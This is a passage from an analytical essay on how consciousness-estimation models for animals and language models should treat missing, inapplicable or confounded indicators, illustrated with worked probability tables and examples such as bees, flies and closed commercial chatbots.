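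This approach keeps disagreements visible. The optimist and the sceptic differ over particular indicators, most of them at levels 1 and 2, and research on the inner workings of language models could settle some of those differences. The original Digital Consciousness Model used the mean of 16 surveys, which would have hidden the disagreement between two such people.

The 0.397 and the 0.08 for language models aren't directly comparable because Chandaria and colleagues deliberately made each indicator count for more than it does in the Digital Consciousness Model. But the two approaches could be combined. Someone who thinks the optimist and the sceptic are equally likely to be right can average their results and get 0.20. This keeps each person's settings together, whereas averaging the settings for each indicator and then tossing coins would mostly produce lists that neither would accept.

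## Ratings when evidence is missing or the indicator does not apply

The optimist and the sceptic each had a setting for all 37 indicators, but real sets of ratings have gaps. A rater can be short of a clear answer for at least five reasons, shown here with invented examples:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | No one has searched for nociceptors in a rare beetle |
| Related studies should have shown the property but didn't | Biologists film a spider for years to study its hunting and never see it play |
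| Studies conflict | Half the experiments on a crab find wound guarding and half don't |
| The expert declines to answer | A specialist on language models skips the question about preferences |
| The test makes no sense for this kind of system | A chatbot has no claw to lose, so it can't guard the wound |

A credence of 0.5 suits the crab, where the experiments are evenly balanced, but not the beetle, where there are no experiments to balance.

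### "Unknown" and "not observed"

Rethink Priorities uses two labels when its researchers found no direct evidence about an indicator in a group of organisms. "Unknown" means that they found no indirect empirical evidence either. "Not observed" means that they found only indirect studies, expected the indicator to show up in them, and saw no sign of it. Neither label has a credence range.

"Not observed" is stronger evidence of absence when studies were more likely to detect the property if it was present. Suppose 30 of every 100 spider species play, and years of filming have a 60% chance of recording play in a species that does. Filming all 100 species would record no play in 82 of them: the 70 that don't play and 12 that do. The chance that a species plays despite a "not observed" is then 12 in 82, or about 0.15. If filming had only a 10% chance of recording play, the figure would be 0.28,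 barely below the original 0.30. A "not observed" can therefore lower the credence as much as a "likely no" or hardly at all, so it would help if raters noted how likely the studies were to detect the property.

A rating of "unknown" needn't count against the animal, since evidence can be missing because nobody looked for it. But the rating can still be informative. Biologists may not have studied tool use in earthworms because they are confident they would find none, in which case the gap reflects an informed opinion. An ability in an insect may also be rated "unknown" because several laboratories tested for it, found nothing and didn't publish. Other gaps exist only because an animal is tiny, hard to keep or of no interest to farmers, and these aren't evidence about what it can do.

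### Zero, one half or no entry

In the welfare-range simulation, Duffy kept "unknown" indicators at the default probability of zero, but users can set a different probability for a chosen species' unknowns. She proposed estimating better values in future work. Her list of labels and probabilities has no entry for "not observed".

Under this default, an indicator rated "unknown" adds nothing to an animal's expected total, while one rated "likely no" adds 0.125. Oddly, if researchers tested the animal and concluded that it probably lacks an "unknown" indicator, its total would rise by 0.125, or by 0.625 for the indicators that count five times as much.

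By contrast, Shiller and colleagues' Digital Consciousness Model doesn't update on an indicator for which it has no data, for instance because the experts withheld judgment.

The simplified one-layer model from earlier, with its prior of 1/6, shows how much the choice matters. In every row of this table, nobody has learned anything about the system:

| Entry for each unknown indicator | Estimate with one unknown | Estimate with ten unknowns |
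|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.0005 |
| 0.30, the neutral credence | 0.167 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.47 |
| Left out | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Entering zero when evidence is missing treats ignorance as proof that the indicator is absent, and ten such entries would nearly rule out consciousness. Entering 0.5 isn't neutral under this method either. It raises the estimate when 0.5 is above the neutral credence, but it lowers the estimate from 0.167 to about 0.10 for an indicator that has strong support and is strongly undemanding, meaning that nearly every system should have it.

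Omitting the indicators is the only option in the table that always leaves the prior unchanged. Entering the neutral credence for each indicator can still lower the estimate, to 0.13 with ten entries of 0.30, because the program draws each indicator independently.

When an indicator is left out, the model can still estimate the chance that the system has it from the other evidence, rather than assuming it is absent. In the simplified version, about 58% of conscious systems and 24% of the others have the indicator, so if the remaining evidence had raised the probability of consciousness to 0.5, the model would put the chance of the missing indicator at 0.41. The method goes wrong when the lack of evidence is itself informative, as when nobody has looked for tool use in earthworms because nobody expects to find it.

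### Experts who don't answer

The rule about missing data probably had little effect on the original results, because each of the four systems had at least one complete set of answers.

The six experts who completed the survey on language models probably did not all have an informed opinion on every indicator. Payment for finishing the survey gave them a reason to answer a question rather than skip it. A "don't know" option, paid like any other answer, would let the modellers apply their own rule in those cases.

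*A survey of views about infant consciousness* included an "agnostic" option. Of the 247 people who answered whether newborn babies are typically conscious, 75% said yes, 9% said no and 16% chose "agnostic". Counting each agnostic as half a yes would give 83% in favour, and dropping them would give 90%. Reporting all three groups avoids this choice and shows readers how many people felt unable to say.

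Skipped questions can distort the mean when the people who skip them have something in common. Suppose four experts give a chatbot 0.8 for consistent preferences, while two others leave the question blank because they think talk of a chatbot's preferences is meaningless. The mean is 0.8, but it would be 0.53 if those two had answered 0. Ten of the 16 surveys on language models covered only some of the questions, so this could have happened there, though people may equally have run out of time. A short list of reasons to tick (no time, don't know this system, question unclear, question doesn't apply) would take the experts a few seconds and show why they skipped a question.

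### Inapplicable and confounded indicators

A sceptic who calls a question meaningless is raising a different problem from an expert who hasn't seen the data. Chandaria and colleagues include the sceptic's objection in their calculation by separating three questions that raters can easily confuse: whether anyone can measure the indicator in this kind of system, whether it is present, and how much that reveals about sentience.

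An indicator is inapplicable if the system lacks what is needed to measure it. It is confounded if researchers can measure it but a rival explanation undermines a positive result. If neither problem arises, Chandaria and colleagues call the indicator valid, and figures for its diagnostic strength in humans are a useful starting point.

Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, describe a "sniff test" for unresponsive patients. A doctor presents pleasant and unpleasant smells and uses the patient's sniffing to judge their level of consciousness. A chatbot has no nose, so the probability that it fails to sniff is 1 whether or not it is conscious. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the failure should not change the estimate. Recording the indicator as absent would wrongly lower the estimate to 0.099 in the one-layer model.

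Chandaria and colleagues call this the central error the measurement literature warns against, and cite Peters (2026), *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts*. Peters starts from the premise that consciousness science developed almost entirely around humans. Its background assumptions let researchers generalise from one person to another, but don't automatically extend to animals or machines.

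On some theories, having no body is a fair reason to doubt that a chatbot is conscious. The Digital Consciousness Model already has a feature for having a body that the system can control, and a chatbot's lack of one belongs there. If the same list also had entries for sniffing, limping and wound guarding, and the rater marked each of them absent, the missing body would count against the chatbot four times.

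The rule is easy to break by accident. In their made-up fly example, Chandaria and colleagues activate only the behavioral indicators that don't need language, and remark that no fly passes any version of a conversational test for consciousness. A fly can't talk, so by their own definition those tests are inapplicable and shouldn't count as failures. The effect on the score is small here, since the fly still gets 0.913 overall, but it would be larger for someone who gave behavior most of the weight.

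*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* warns that relying on verbal report risks underestimating consciousness in species that can't describe their mental states and overestimating it in language models. Verbal report doesn't apply to the fly, and in a chatbot it is confounded because the chatbot learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that after a model's main training, developers usually also steer what it says about its own possible consciousness. A chatbot's denial that it is conscious is therefore no better as evidence than a claim that it is.

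Confounding changes the diagnostic strength of an indicator by an amount that depends on the population. Bayne and colleagues use the example of following commands. In one test, researchers ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis and check whether the brain activity matches that of healthy people. If, to use invented figures, 60% of conscious patients and only 2% of unconscious ones pass, the likelihood ratio is 30. If developers train chatbots to obey instructions, perhaps 99% would follow a command whether or not they were conscious, and the ratio would be 1. Partial confounding would put the ratio between 1 and 30. Bayne and colleagues think even a test with many false positives can be useful if it shifts the probability a little.

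The discount for imitation should therefore go into the diagnostic strength, and the rating should record only whether the chatbot has the indicator. Experts who fill in the Digital Consciousness Model's survey can't discount the strength, because the model uses the same strengths for chickens, humans and language models. They can express a worry about imitation only by lowering a credence. If the modellers later weakened the indicator for language models as well, they would be discounting twice. Chandaria and colleagues say that the strengths should depend on the population, but their online tool has only one set, based on humans, and users who want another have to change the code.

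It's also unclear how to estimate indicator strengths for AI systems. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (2026) explains that estimating them directly would require a group of AI systems already known to be conscious or not, and no such group exists. Anyone who applies an animal indicator to an AI system has to assume that some of the indicator's connection to consciousness carries over, so even rating an indicator "valid" for a chatbot is partly an assumption.

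Peters proposes basing that assumption on explicit judgments of how similar the systems are. As Chandaria and colleagues summarise it, a statistical model would separate a population's real properties from the distortion in each test, and researchers would predict the distortion in advance from measured similarities. A low score could then mean that the property is missing or that the test has stopped working, and researchers would use the model to weigh the two explanations. This is still a research plan. A table of indicators could already adopt a simpler scheme from Bayne and colleagues, who mark each pairing of a test and a population as usable, inapplicable, possibly usable after more development, or usable with unclear meaning. They treat confidence in a test's error rates separately, which *All animals are conscious in their own way* lists as "rational confidence".

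### Little-studied animals and closed AI models

The treatment of missing evidence matters most for whatever researchers have studied least. Even for honey bees, which are among the better-studied invertebrates, about a third of the indicators in the invertebrate table have no clear evidence either way. The bee's score of 63.3% in effect counts these indicators as zeros. Leaving them out would raise the score to about 97%, which is surely too high, given publication bias.

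Duffy had less evidence for black soldier flies than for fruit flies, which are among the most studied animals in biology. The Rethink Priorities researchers hadn't given personal estimates for black soldier flies in 2019, so Duffy borrowed the starting probabilities of fruit flies. The average for fruit flies then rose from 0.43 to 0.45, while the average for black soldier flies fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the insects. But Duffy also counted each unstudied indicator as absent, and warns readers to be cautious about the lower figures for invertebrates for this reason. It seems inconsistent to borrow a close relative's starting probability but none of its indicators.

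Outside researchers can talk to the latest commercial AI models but can't inspect their internals, and Shiller and colleagues add that findings about last year's open models are of uncertain value for this year's. The available evidence is therefore mostly about behavior, which is where chatbots do best. In the Digital Consciousness Model, stances based on observable behavior tend to be more favorable to language models than stances based on a particular architecture.

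Suppose a closed model has four of six behavioral indicators, and would turn out to have one of six internal ones if anybody could look. All 12 have the same strength as in the one-layer example. The estimates are:

| Treatment of the six internal indicators | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The true values, if researchers could see them | 0.20 |
| All entered as 0 | 0.05 |
| All entered as 0.5 | 0.73 |
| All left out | 0.67 |
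| All entered as 1/6, the rate in similar open models | 0.25 |

Leaving out indicators with missing evidence does badly here because the hidden indicators are less favourable than the visible ones, though it worked well for indicators that nobody knew anything about. A company's secrecy could more than triple the estimate for its model, whereas it would cut the estimate to a quarter if raters entered zeros for the hidden indicators.

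The rule can also give obscure systems higher estimates than well-understood ones. Shiller and colleagues chose the language models of 2024 partly because enough people understood them to rate them reliably, and they expect trouble finding many experts on less familiar systems. A program that nobody could rate would stay at the prior of 0.17, about twice the 0.08 for those language models. Printing the number of rated indicators beside each estimate would stop readers from taking the estimates as a ranking.

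Of the methods in the table, borrowing a figure from similar systems comes closest to the true one, and Duffy's program already allows this for animals. But the borrowed figure is only as reliable as the comparison. Biologists may have chosen to study a related species because it looked clever, and a new AI model may differ from open models in the parts its developer keeps secret.
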